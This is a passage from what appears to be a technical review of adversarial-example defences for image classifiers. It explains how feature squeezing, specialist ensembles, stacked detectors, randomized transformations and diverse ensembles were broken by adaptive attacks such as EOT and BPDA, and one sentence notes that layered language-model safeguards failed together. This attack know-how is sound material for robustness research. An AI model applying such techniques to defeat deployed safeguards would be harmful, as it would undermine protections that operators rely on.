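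Feature squeezing worked well against attackers who were unaware of it. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) report in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* that even a version comparing only the original with the smoothed image distinguished clean from adversarial inputs with 98.80% accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. However, it also rejected a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 images. They left adaptive attackers for later work.

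He and colleagues first attacked each squeezing method alone. They built the median filter into the network and took gradients through it. BPDA did not exist yet, so for colour reduction they attacked the network without the rounding. After each step they checked whether the rounded image happened to be misclassified too, and they repeated the search from several random starts. Against the full detector, they followed the gradients of the original and smoothed branches equally and kept only images whose score across all three branches stayed below 0.3076, a threshold from Xu and colleagues' experiments. Every attack in this table succeeded on every image:

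| Average L2 distortion needed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone (2 by 2 pixels) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction alone (1 bit, 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing added almost no protection. Fooling the full detector took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone on MNIST, but 36% less on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the detector also rated successful adversarial images as less suspicious on average than clean ones (0.168 against 0.225).

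The CIFAR-10 result is odd, because an image that beats the full detector usually beats colour reduction as well. If the score is below 0.3076, colour reduction can change one class's lead over another by at most 0.3076, so a wrong class that leads by more than that on the original image must still lead afterwards. The closest image that beats colour reduction alone should be at least about as close as the closest one that beats the full detector. The attack that needed 0.945 must have missed that image, which is unsurprising because it had no gradient through the rounding step. The MNIST figures come from the same kind of search, so the 23% is only a rough measure of what the combination adds.

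Xu and colleagues replied in the version of *Feature Squeezing* published at a security conference in 2018. They ran the attack on 100 digits with their own network and a much stricter threshold of 0.0029. Its success rate fell to 68%, or 24% when it had to make the network predict the least likely class. But the attack could change the image by any amount, so its failures are a sign that it was weak.

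In the second test, they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common budget for MNIST, and the attack succeeded on at most 1% of images. The attack had been free to make bigger changes (its largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79), so clipping spoiled it. A fair test would search within the budget from the start. Still, there is a sound reason to expect some protection. A change of 0.3 cannot push a pixel darker than 0.2 or brighter than 0.8 across the black-and-white cutoff at 0.5, and most pixels in a handwritten digit are that dark or that bright. This reasoning does not apply to photographs, which have no such gap between their colours.

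An attacker may not even need to know about the detector. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran standard attacks that ignored the squeezing but raised κ, which made the network more confident in the wrong class and the mistake more likely to survive squeezing. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at κ = 50, while average distortion grew from 0.274 to 1.416. On MNIST, a variant of the attack reached 95% with an average distortion of 3.26. The high detection rates had depended partly on attacks that stopped as soon as the wrong class had a modest lead.

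### Specialists and a generalist

The second defence is the specialists+1 ensemble. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that one-step adversarial examples made from a given class are mostly misclassified into a few other classes. For each class, they form one set from the most frequent wrong labels, adding labels until the set covers at least 80% of the mistakes, and a second set from all remaining classes. They train one specialist network on only the images in each set's classes, and one generalist on all classes. For ten digit classes, this gives 21 networks. Every class belongs to exactly one set in each pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it.

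If all eleven of these networks choose the same class, the ensemble averages their probabilities, and its confidence is usually high. Otherwise it averages all 21 networks. The ten specialists that were not trained on a class give it almost no probability, so no class can then get much more than 11/21, or 0.52. Rejecting images with confidence below about 0.5 therefore catches most disagreements. Abbasi and Gagné tested this on adversarial examples made against a separate network, so the examples were not optimized to fool all eleven networks.

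He and colleagues made unanimity the goal. They picked a random target class t for each image and added up the penalty over every network that can vote for it:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σ Jⱼ(x′), summed over all networks j whose set contains t.

Each loss term Jⱼ stops falling once its network is fooled, as it should in an attack on an ensemble. The attack made all the networks agree on a wrong label for every MNIST image tried, with an average distortion of 2.50. The researchers did not attack the CIFAR-10 version because its networks were too inaccurate to be confident even on clean images.

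They put the increase over a single network at 81%, which probably overstates the effect of the ensemble. The figure matches a baseline of 1.38, their average for untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong class, but the attack on the ensemble had to produce a particular one. Carlini and Wagner needed 2.05 for targeted attacks on an ordinary MNIST network, and the increase over that baseline is only 22%. The networks differ, so neither percentage is exact.

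The specialists did not help most against the confusions Abbasi and Gagné designed them for. In the 33 cases where the random target was a class that adversarial examples of the true class are often mistaken for, the average distortion was only 1.86. A later paper on specialist ensembles, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), reports considerably lower white-box attack success than for a single network or a plain ensemble. This is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was also designed to produce a unanimous vote.

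### Three unrelated detectors

The last combination joined three detectors that nobody had designed to work together, all guarding the same CIFAR-10 classifier:

- Gong and colleagues train a second network to tell clean images from adversarial ones.
- Metzen and colleagues do the same, but their detector reads the classifier's inner layers instead of the image.
- Feinman and colleagues estimate how close the classifier's last hidden layer is to its usual values for the predicted class, and flag images that are unusual.

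The combination refuses an image if any detector objects. Each detector j gives a score Dⱼ(x) that is above zero when it considers the image adversarial, so the combined score is D(x) = max Dⱼ(x). He and colleagues then used a construction from Carlini and Wagner that folds the classifier F, with N classes, and the detectors into one classifier G with N + 1 classes:

G(x)ᵢ = F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N,

G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · max F(x) for i = N + 1.

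The extra class stands for "adversarial". If the highest ordinary logit is 10 and D(x) = 0.2, the extra class gets 12, so G rejects the image. If D(x) = −0.2, the extra class gets 8 and the ordinary prediction stands. This requires the highest ordinary logit to be positive. An attack that makes G predict any wrong class other than the extra one has fooled the classifier and all three detectors, and the attacker can use the original loss unchanged. Multiplying by the highest ordinary logit keeps the extra score on the same scale as the others. Otherwise it might be hard to find a value of c that works throughout the search.

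The average distortion rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, an increase of about 60%. Carlini and Wagner had measured increases on CIFAR-10 of under 5% for Gong's detector and 34% for Metzen's. Feinman's detector did not work at all on CIFAR-10, because it rated 80% of adversarial images as more typical than the originals. Carlini and Wagner had used a different network, so the percentages are only loosely comparable, but the combination seems to have increased the distortion an attacker needed by more than any single detector did.

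He and colleagues suspected that transfer made the attack easier. They made adversarial examples against each detector separately and checked how often these also fooled the other two:

| Also fools | Made against Gong | Made against Metzen | Made against Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 51% | 21% |
| Metzen | 43% | 100% | 18% |
| Feinman | 96% | 92% | 100% |

The high transfer in the bottom row is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because a detector that hardly works on CIFAR-10 would miss most adversarial examples anyway. The table has no column for examples made without targeting any detector, so it cannot separate shared weaknesses from ineffectiveness. Between the two detectors that had some effect, adversarial examples transferred about half the time. These detectors do differ, but the joint attack still beat them because it never relied on transfer. Alotaibi and Ahmed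 (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, included the kind of control this table lacks when they measured seven stacked safeguards for language models. They found that the safeguards did not fail independently, largely because some harmful requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that refusing adversarial images is, in principle, not much easier than labelling them correctly. Detectors had attracted so much work because refusing seemed easier. Suppose a defence accepts and correctly labels a clean image, and either refuses or correctly labels every version of it within distance ε. Given a version altered by at most ε/2, one can search all the images within ε/2 of that version for one the defence accepts, and use its label. The search must succeed because the clean original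 is among those images. Any image it finds lies within ε of the original, so the label is correct. The search would take far too long to be practical, but it turns any robust detector into a classifier that is robust at half the distance. Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

### What the extra distortion is worth

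He and colleagues used a random sample of 100 test images for each data set and dropped those the network already got wrong. This sample is large enough to show that the attacks work, since a defence that stopped even 5% of them would probably have stopped at least one. It is less adequate for comparing distortions. On MNIST, reducing colours to between 4 and 7 bits should hardly matter, yet the average distortion varied between 1.33 and 1.44, so differences of a few percent are not meaningful.

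The attacks had no limit on distortion, so they count against these defences only if the changes were small. They were small on CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.18 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each value by less than one level out of 255, and 0.601 changes each by about three. On MNIST, the distortion of 4.76 needed to defeat feature squeezing is equivalent to switching 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white. He and colleagues call this "very small", but Carlini and Wagner write that people begin to notice the changes at 3.81. Feature squeezing therefore made attacks on handwritten digits appreciably harder, mostly through colour reduction.

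Testing with a fixed distortion budget would have given a clearer answer. With the common L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the joined detectors would probably stop few attacks. Some images would survive this particular attack on feature squeezing, because its average distortion was above 0.5, but the average isn't enough to work out how many. Without that number, these defences can't be compared with adversarial training.

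The study also covered only three combinations. None had more than 21 networks, and none was trained to make its members disagree under attack, although such training can help in principle. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* that enough varied weak defences make a strong one. They trained 22 networks for CIFAR-100, each on images altered in a different way, and took a majority vote. Their white-box attack fooled the vote on 7.4% of images when the change was limited to 5% of the image's L2 norm, and on 71.8% when the limit was 27.5%, which is large enough to see. But the attack took single gradient steps against one member at a time, and an attack on all 22 together would probably have needed a smaller change. Even so, the vote's error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than that of one undefended network in most settings. Meng and colleagues also count the attacker's time as protection,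 since the strongest examples took 34 seconds each, 170 times as long as an attack that ignores the defence. That delay matters little to an attacker who needs only one image.

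## Averaging over resized, shifted and noisy copies of an image

A defender can build an ensemble from a single network by giving it several altered copies of the same image and combining its answers. Most image classifiers already tolerate a small shift or change of size, but an adversarial change is tuned to the exact position of every pixel, so defenders hope that moving the image will disrupt it.

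### Moving the image under the perturbation

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) proposed an early version in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. A foveation selects one region of the image, and the network classifies only that region. The name comes from the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. Luo and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where objects appear at many positions and sizes.

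Their argument refines the linear picture of Goodfellow and colleagues. Near an image with an object it recognises, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with weights w. After a crop T, the score for the right class is then about

f(T(x + δ)) ≈ f(T(x)) + w · T(δ).

After cropping, f(T(x)) stays close to f(x), because the network has learned to recognise objects at different positions and sizes. But the attacker matched each pixel's change in δ to the weight at that pixel. Cropping and enlarging moves these changes onto other weights, where many of them cancel, much as random noise does. Luo and colleagues report that a foveation restores accuracy almost to its level without an attack. They say this holds even if the attacker has prepared for a foveation, because the defender can use a different one. They assume the attacker prepares for only one crop.

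### Random choices the attacker cannot know

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence that enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and then places it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide. The network classifies one of the 12,528 possible versions, so the defence acts like an ensemble that picks a member at random.

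They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly without the defence. With the defence, Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, still classified 97.3% of them correctly. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, it raised accuracy from 0% to 96.9% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only from 33.0% to 52.4% under a one-step attack with a budget of 10 levels. The 96.9% figure is weak evidence of robustness, because Carlini and Wagner's images can lie just past the border between two classes, where a slight shift may be enough to undo them. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence still came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where adversarial training alone would have come 56th.

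Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and used a fixed selection of the 12,528 versions. Athalye and colleagues thought this attack had overfitted to its selection. Their EOT attack draws new versions at every step, without needing to go through all 12,528, and it cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Guo, Rana and colleagues, whose work appeared at the same 2018 conference, tried five transformations on ImageNet:

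- cropping and rescaling, with predictions averaged over random crops;
- rounding pixel values to fewer levels;
- JPEG compression;
- deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly;
- "quilting", which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images.

The best of these defences kept more than 60% accuracy under the strongest attack that Guo, Rana and colleagues tried. They attributed much of this to random choices that the attacker could not see. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against the random crops, BPDA (which on the backward pass skips any step without a useful derivative) against rounding and JPEG, and both against the last two. They reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo, Rana and colleagues had considered, and could make the network give any wrong answer they chose. EOT's success against random crops is also evidence against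 the foveation argument, since a different crop doesn't help if the attack was designed to work across crops in general.

### Why the attacker can average too

Suppose a defence draws a transformation t at random, and p(t(x)) is the network's list of class probabilities for the transformed image. If the defence averages over many draws, its answer is close to

g(x) = E[ p(t(x)) ].

The individual draws are random, but g is an ordinary fixed function of the image. A white-box attacker has the code that makes the draws, and can attack g as follows:

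1. Draw a transformation from the same distribution as the defence. Once drawn, it works like one more layer at the front of the network.
2. Run the transformed copy through the network and take the gradient all the way back to the original pixels. If the transformation moved the image three pixels to the right, this step moves the gradient three pixels to the left.
3. Repeat with other draws and average the gradients.
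4. Take a PGD step on the original image, and start again with new draws.

Keeping the random draws secret adds little, because the attacker doesn't need to guess which transformation the defender will draw. The attacker needs a change that works on most copies, and the average gradient points towards one. Whether such a change exists within the budget depends on g, which may be more robust than the network alone. When the transformation adds enough random noise, a proof can guarantee some robustness.

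The average in step 3 is only an estimate, and a poor estimate can make a weak defence look strong. If a pixel's gradient varies between draws roughly normally, with a standard deviation five times its mean, a single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, an average of ten draws 74%, and an average of forty 90%. PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so with one draw per step it moves that pixel in the wrong direction 42% of the time. Extra steps can make up for this if each uses new draws, but not if they all reuse the same few, because the attack then optimises the average over those few.

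Tramèr and colleagues measured how averaging strengthens attacks on ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. A 200-step attack without averaging left ME-Net 35% accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in line with the published result. Averaging over 40 draws at each step reduced this to 15%. When ME-Net was adversarially trained, the same change reduced its accuracy from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone.

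Averaging at the wrong stage also fails, as it did in Mixup Inference, a defence by Pang and colleagues. It blends 60% of the input image with 40% of a randomly chosen image that the network assigns to another class, repeats this 15 times, and averages the logits. The blending weakens the attacker's change by 40% and moves the image far from the point where the change was designed to work. On an adversarially trained network with 42.5% robust accuracy, the reported accuracy with the defence was 63.4% against an attacker unaware of it and about 57% against one who knew of it.

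The second attacker had run PGD several times and averaged the finished adversarial examples. If each run fails because its gradients are too noisy, averaging the results is unlikely to help. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack and averaged over the blends at each step. With 50 steps, accuracy fell to 43.9%, 1.4 points above that of the network without the defence. They expected more steps or repetitions to lower it further.

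### Stacking many transformations

Raff and colleagues took the idea furthest in 2019 with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), BaRT randomly picks transformations from ten groups, including swirls, noise, zooms, colour changes and JPEG compression, and randomises their order and settings. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet. They had tested BaRT against EOT and BPDA together, so it seemed to withstand the methods that broke the 2018 defences.

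Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) examined this result in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. Raff and colleagues could not release their code, so the group rebuilt the defence with 26 transformations and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255. Clean accuracy was 88.1%. The original attack, which replaced most transformations on the backward pass with small networks trained to imitate them, reduced accuracy to 52.3%. Treating every transformation instead as if it left the image unchanged reduced it to 36.5%, and using the exact gradient wherever one existed reduced it to 25.2%.

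One reason for the failure is that the networks could not imitate the transformations accurately. They had six small layers, so each output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, but a crop of a 224-pixel image can move its contents much further. They had also been trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they received images already altered by other transformations. With several transformations in a row, one bad imitation could ruin the whole gradient. As with the defence that Carlini broke in 2024, the evaluation had used BPDA where it wasn't needed.

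Sitawarin and colleagues then tested whether a better choice of transformations would resist attack. They took 33 types, substituted smooth versions for those without a usable derivative, and searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest robust accuracy. The defence averages the probabilities over many transformed copies of each image. The table shows the percentage of images it classified correctly.

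| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04 | 81.12 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46 | 61.13 |
| PGD with EOT | 70.79 | 33.83 |
| New attack | 6.34 | 29.91 |

All three attacks take the randomness into account, yet on Imagenette they leave anything from 85% to 6%. The group explains the differences by how much the gradient varies between draws. In theory, an attack with T noisy steps ends with an error of order 1/T + σ/√T on a well-behaved problem, where σ measures that variation, so noisy gradients mean slow progress. The new attack makes three changes to deal with this:

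- Plain EOT computes the cross-entropy loss of each copy and averages the losses. The new attack averages the copies' logits first, and then maximises the lead of the highest wrong class over the right one. Cross-entropy gives almost no gradient for a copy that the network classifies confidently and correctly, and a large one for a copy it already gets wrong, so the estimate depends heavily on which copies happen to come up. With the new loss, every copy has the same weight.
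- The network has shortcuts that carry signals past its blocks of layers. The attack halves the gradient that comes through the blocks, a technique that other researchers had developed to make adversarial examples transfer. It helps here because the attacker sees only some of the possible copies and needs the change to transfer to the rest.
- The attack combines several running averages of earlier gradients, so old draws continue to help.

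Using only the running averages reduced accuracy on Imagenette to 23%, while using only the other two changes reduced it to 51%. The full attack keeps improving for more than a thousand steps.

AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, which may happen by chance when the model is randomised. Its version for randomised models did even worse, leaving accuracy on Imagenette at 88.62%, barely lower than with no attack. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore poor evidence that a defence of this kind works, even when the attack uses EOT.

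The CIFAR-10 model kept 29.91% accuracy, while an ordinary network drops to 0%. But adversarial training without any transformations kept 45.30% on CIFAR-10 and 37.10% on Imagenette. Combining the two lowered these figures to 41.30% and 8.68%. The group used 50 attack steps per training image and suspects that this was too few to produce examples worth learning from.

### Flips and crops on a network that is already robust

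Averaging can make an adversarially trained network more robust if the defender doesn't choose the copies at random. In 2021, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*. They averaged the network's scores for the original image, its mirror image and a few crops shifted by up to four pixels. They fixed the crops in advance, and all these operations only move pixels, so their gradients are exact and AutoAttack can attack the whole average as it would a single network.

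The method raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by an average of 2.04 points for seven published CIFAR-10 models and 1.29 points for three CIFAR-100 models. Clean accuracy barely changed. The strongest CIFAR-10 model gained the least, rising from 63.29% to 64.55%.

Several checks suggest that these gains are real. On a smaller network, running the strongest gradient attack for 100 steps instead of 50 lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, and at a budget of 64/255 accuracy fell to 0.01%. The gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks on every model. Pérez and colleagues report the best set of transformations for each model, which slightly overstates the benefit of averaging. But on the one CIFAR-10 model where they list every set, the mirror image alone added 1.70 of the 2.38 points, so the choice of set doesn't explain most of the gain.

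Averaging a network's outputs over an image and its mirror image probably gives a small gain. As in the linear case, averaging helps against an L∞ attacker only where the members' weights cancel. A network that has learned from mirrored images is about equally confident in both views, but its weights for the two won't match exactly, so some of them will cancel.

Averaging over transformed copies helps only if the network has seen those transformations in training. Classifying a blurred copy lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 points, and averaging over crops also lowered it for a network trained without them. The method does not make an undefended network robust either. On CIFAR-10, it raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 16.18% to 29.81%, but only against attacks with a budget of 2/255. Pérez and colleagues chose this much smaller budget because the usual ones reduce such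 networks to about 0%.

### Averaging inside the network

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim larger gains in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*. Stochastic resonance is a signal-processing technique that adds small disturbances to a signal before rounding it, then averages the results to recover detail that rounding would lose. Here the disturbances are shifts of the image by up to d pixels in each direction, which gives (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 for d = 3. The network, which needs no retraining, computes features for every copy. The defence then realigns and averages these feature maps, and the remaining layers classify the average.

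The group tested an adaptive attack that takes gradients through every shifted copy. The attack needs no EOT because the defence's shifts are not random. The results below are for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, whose clean accuracy stayed at about 85%.

| Defence and attacker | PGD, 100 steps | Worst of four attacks on each image | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 46.37 | 45.90 | 44.11 |
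| Averaging, attacker unaware | 55.17 | 53.68 | 49.78 |
| Averaging, attacker aware | 52.39 | 50.95 | not reported |

Against an attacker who knows the defence, the gain is about 5 or 6 points instead of 8 or 9. That would still be more than twice what flips and crops added on average, but the evidence is weaker because Lao and colleagues report no AutoAttack result for this attacker. Without averaging, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to almost 2 points below what the other four attacks combined did, so 50.95% is probably also too high.

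Measurements suggest that averaging shrinks the attacker's disturbance less than the theory behind the defence predicts. If the attacker's change disturbed the features of each copy independently, averaging N copies would shrink the disturbance to 1/√N of its size, or 14% for 49 copies. But under an adaptive attack on an ImageNet network, the group found that the disturbances in different copies were correlated, with averages ranging from 0.09 to 0.41 depending on the layer and above 0.3 in most of the deeper layers. At a correlation of 0.36, and with disturbances of equal size, averaging 49 copies would shrink the disturbance only to about 61% of its size.

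The paper reports that averaging raised the accuracy of a network without adversarial training from 0.03% to 65.38% under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is more than many adversarially trained models achieve. It gives no result for this network against an attacker who knows about the averaging, and the record of Xie's and Guo's defences is a reason to expect much lower accuracy there.

Lao and colleagues also count the time and memory that the adaptive attack requires as an advantage of their defence. The attack took eight times as long and needed 10.6 gigabytes of memory for one ImageNet-sized image instead of 0.35. An attacker can easily save memory by first computing the averaged features, finding the gradient with respect to that average, and then passing it back through the copies one at a time. The attack would still take longer, but Athalye and colleagues had already rejected the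 idea that slowing an attack counts as robustness.

### When the pooling rule stops mattering

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes SAFER, an add-on for models that keep adjusting themselves to the unlabelled images they receive. Attacks on such a model can do lasting harm because it also learns from the altered images. Koziak and Guo tested SAFER against an attacker who knew about it.

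SAFER makes four random copies of each image, all blurred or stripped of fine detail and some altered in other ways too. It compares the network's features across the copies and the original, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and averages the predictions for the rest, giving more weight to versions that agree. Blurring is meant to weaken the attacker's change in every copy, so the original should be the version that agrees least.

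The main tests used adversarial examples made on a separate model with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives average accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Tent is the self-adjusting method that SAFER was added to.

| Method | No attack | Every image attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tent alone | 85.35 | 27.83 |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.59 | 75.82 |
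| SAFER, plain mean | 84.34 | 76.78 |
| SAFER, weighted by agreement | 84.46 | 78.36 |
| SAFER, weighted, worst view discarded | 84.55 | 79.83 |

The full rule is 3 points better than a plain mean. JPEG compression alone comes within 4 points of the full rule, so most of the benefit comes from disturbing the attacker's change in some way. On the paintings, SAFER kept 73.10% against PGD and 73.31% against AutoAttack, and doubling the budget still left more than 65%. In all these tests, the attacker targeted the other model and ignored SAFER.

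Koziak and Guo then ran EOT through SAFER's random copies. Accuracy on the paintings fell to between 13% and 18% with one draw per step, and to between 6% and 7% with eight, not far above the 1% to 2% of Tent alone. The plain mean and the weighted rules gave almost the same results, and the pair conclude that the weakness lies in the random copies. An attack that averages over the copies finds a change that survives the blurring and makes the model misclassify most of them at once, so the copy that agrees least with the others is no longer the one causing the mistake.

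## Ensembles trained to make different mistakes

Resized, shifted or noisy copies of an image all pass through the same network, so one change to the image can fool the network on most of them. A defender with more computing power can train several networks to make different mistakes. Three such defences appeared at leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated all three.

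### What diversity can buy

Extending the earlier linear example to members that partly overlap gives an idea of how much protection to expect. Suppose M linear members each give the right class a lead of m over some wrong class, and a change δ to the image turns member i's lead into m + wᵢ·δ. The vector wᵢ is the member's gradient, and all M gradients have the same L2 length ‖w‖. An ensemble that averages logits has a lead of m + w̄·δ, where w̄ is the average of the gradients. The cheapest way to remove this lead is to move the image directly against w̄, which takes a change of L2 length m/‖w̄‖. If every pair of gradients has the same cosine similarity c (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), then

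‖w̄‖² = ‖w‖² · (1 + (M − 1)c) / M.

The nearest error is therefore further away than a single member's by a factor of

√( M / (1 + (M − 1)c) ).

Aligned gradients (c = 1) give a factor of 1, so the extra members add nothing. Orthogonal gradients (c = 0) give √M, or 1.73 for three members. Even partial alignment removes much of the benefit. At c = 0.5, three members give a factor of 1.22, and adding more members can't raise it above 1.41. Gradients that partly oppose each other would give more than √M, but if they cancel completely, the average no longer responds to the image and can't classify anything.

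A factor of 1.73 is small. He et al. needed an average L2 distortion of 0.214 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and 1.73 times that is 0.37, which is still below the common budget of 0.5.

Under an L∞ limit, the attacker needs a budget of m divided by the sum of the absolute values in w̄, and orthogonal gradients may not help at all. For example, two members with gradients (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) use separate pixels. Their average is (½, ½, ½, ½), whose absolute values add up to 2, the same as for each member alone, so the ensemble gains nothing. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, but their average is (1, 0), so the attacker needs twice the budget required against either member alone. Most of the defences below face L∞ attacks, so averaging helps only if their members' gradients have opposite signs on some of the same pixels.

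### Disagreement about the wrong classes

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) train several networks together so that they agree on the right class and disagree about the others. Given a photograph of a dog, all of them should rank "dog" first, but one might divide its remaining probability among cat, horse and deer while another divides it among ship, truck and frog.

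Let Fₖ be member k's list of class probabilities and F̄ the average over the members. Take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescale them to a vector vₖ of length 1, and let D be the determinant of the table of all dot products vᵢ·vⱼ. For two members, D = 1 − (v₁·v₂)², which is 0 when they spread their doubt identically and 1 when they have no wrong class in common. Training minimises

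Σₖ −log Fₖ(y) − α·H(F̄) − β·log D.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss of each member. H is the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread, and the constants α and β set the weight of each extra term. The entropy term is needed because without it the ideal network gives the right class a probability of 100%, which leaves none for the wrong classes. With three members, ten classes and α = 2, as in the main experiments, the ideal ensemble gives the right class about 59%. Each member divides the other 41% evenly between three wrong classes, to which the other two members give zero probability.

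This objective controls the networks' predictions on training images but does not directly constrain their gradients, which determine how much an attacker has to change the image.

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three small networks (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, a plain ensemble kept 23.4% accuracy and one trained for diversity kept 48.4%. Training with the entropy term alone gave 43.2%, so most of the reported gain was achieved without the term that rewards diversity, although the entropy term by itself also made the members more diverse.

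Their PGD attack took only ten steps of ε/10, which add up to ε, so a pixel value that starts at the wrong end of its permitted range can only reach the middle. Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that the diverse ensemble seemed to rival adversarial training. Under BIM, which is PGD without the random start, it kept 31.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, while an adversarially trained ensemble kept 27.8%. The original tests had covered many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD and could fail for the same reason.

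The group attacked the released model again at a budget of 0.01, strengthening the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as published, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack added | 5% |
| Boundary-following attack repeated | 0% |

Using more than 250 steps made no further difference. Unlike PGD, the boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves towards the original along the border between right and wrong answers.

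PGD caused most of the accuracy loss once it had enough room and time, so the published attack had mainly failed to converge. Some gradient masking may also have been present. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained an eight-network version that kept 4.9% accuracy under a white-box attack at a budget of 0.02, but only 0.4% on adversarial examples transferred from other ensembles.

### Codewords

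Verma and Swami's 2019 defence borrows an idea from data transmission, where senders add redundant bits so that receivers can repair errors. It gives each class a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and trains one network for each position in the row. Six networks could tell four classes apart like this:

| Class | Network 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
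| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Network 1 learns to separate dogs and ships from cats and trucks, while network 3 separates dogs and trucks from cats and ships. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the six outputs. Any two codewords here differ in four places, so a single wrong network can't change the answer. Each network also learns a different task, which should make adversarial examples less likely to transfer between networks.

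A white-box attacker doesn't need transfer and can use the code to choose which networks to attack. To get a cat classified as a dog, the attacker can ignore networks 5 and 6, which give both classes the same bit, and flip the outputs of any three of the other four.

The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey. Verma and Swami took the steep fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite because accuracy should have fallen much further.

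They found the cause in the code. Each network's raw output z goes through a sigmoid, s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes it between 0 and 1. The code then takes a logarithm when it combines the networks, applies a softmax, and takes another logarithm to compute the attack's cross-entropy loss. These steps would work in exact arithmetic, but computers round. At z = 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to exactly 1, so the computed slope of the sigmoid, s(1 − s), becomes 0. When z is very negative, s can round to 0, which makes its logarithm infinite.

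The group removed the sigmoids and the logarithm that followed them, and replaced the cross-entropy loss with one by Carlini and Wagner that directly measures the correct class's lead. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, and counted an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step, even if a later step undid it. This brought accuracy below 5%.

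### A vote between levels of precision

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, get their diversity from rounding. A low-precision network stores its weights and internal values with only a few bits. With k bits, a value x between 0 and 1 becomes

round((2ᵏ − 1)·x) / (2ᵏ − 1),

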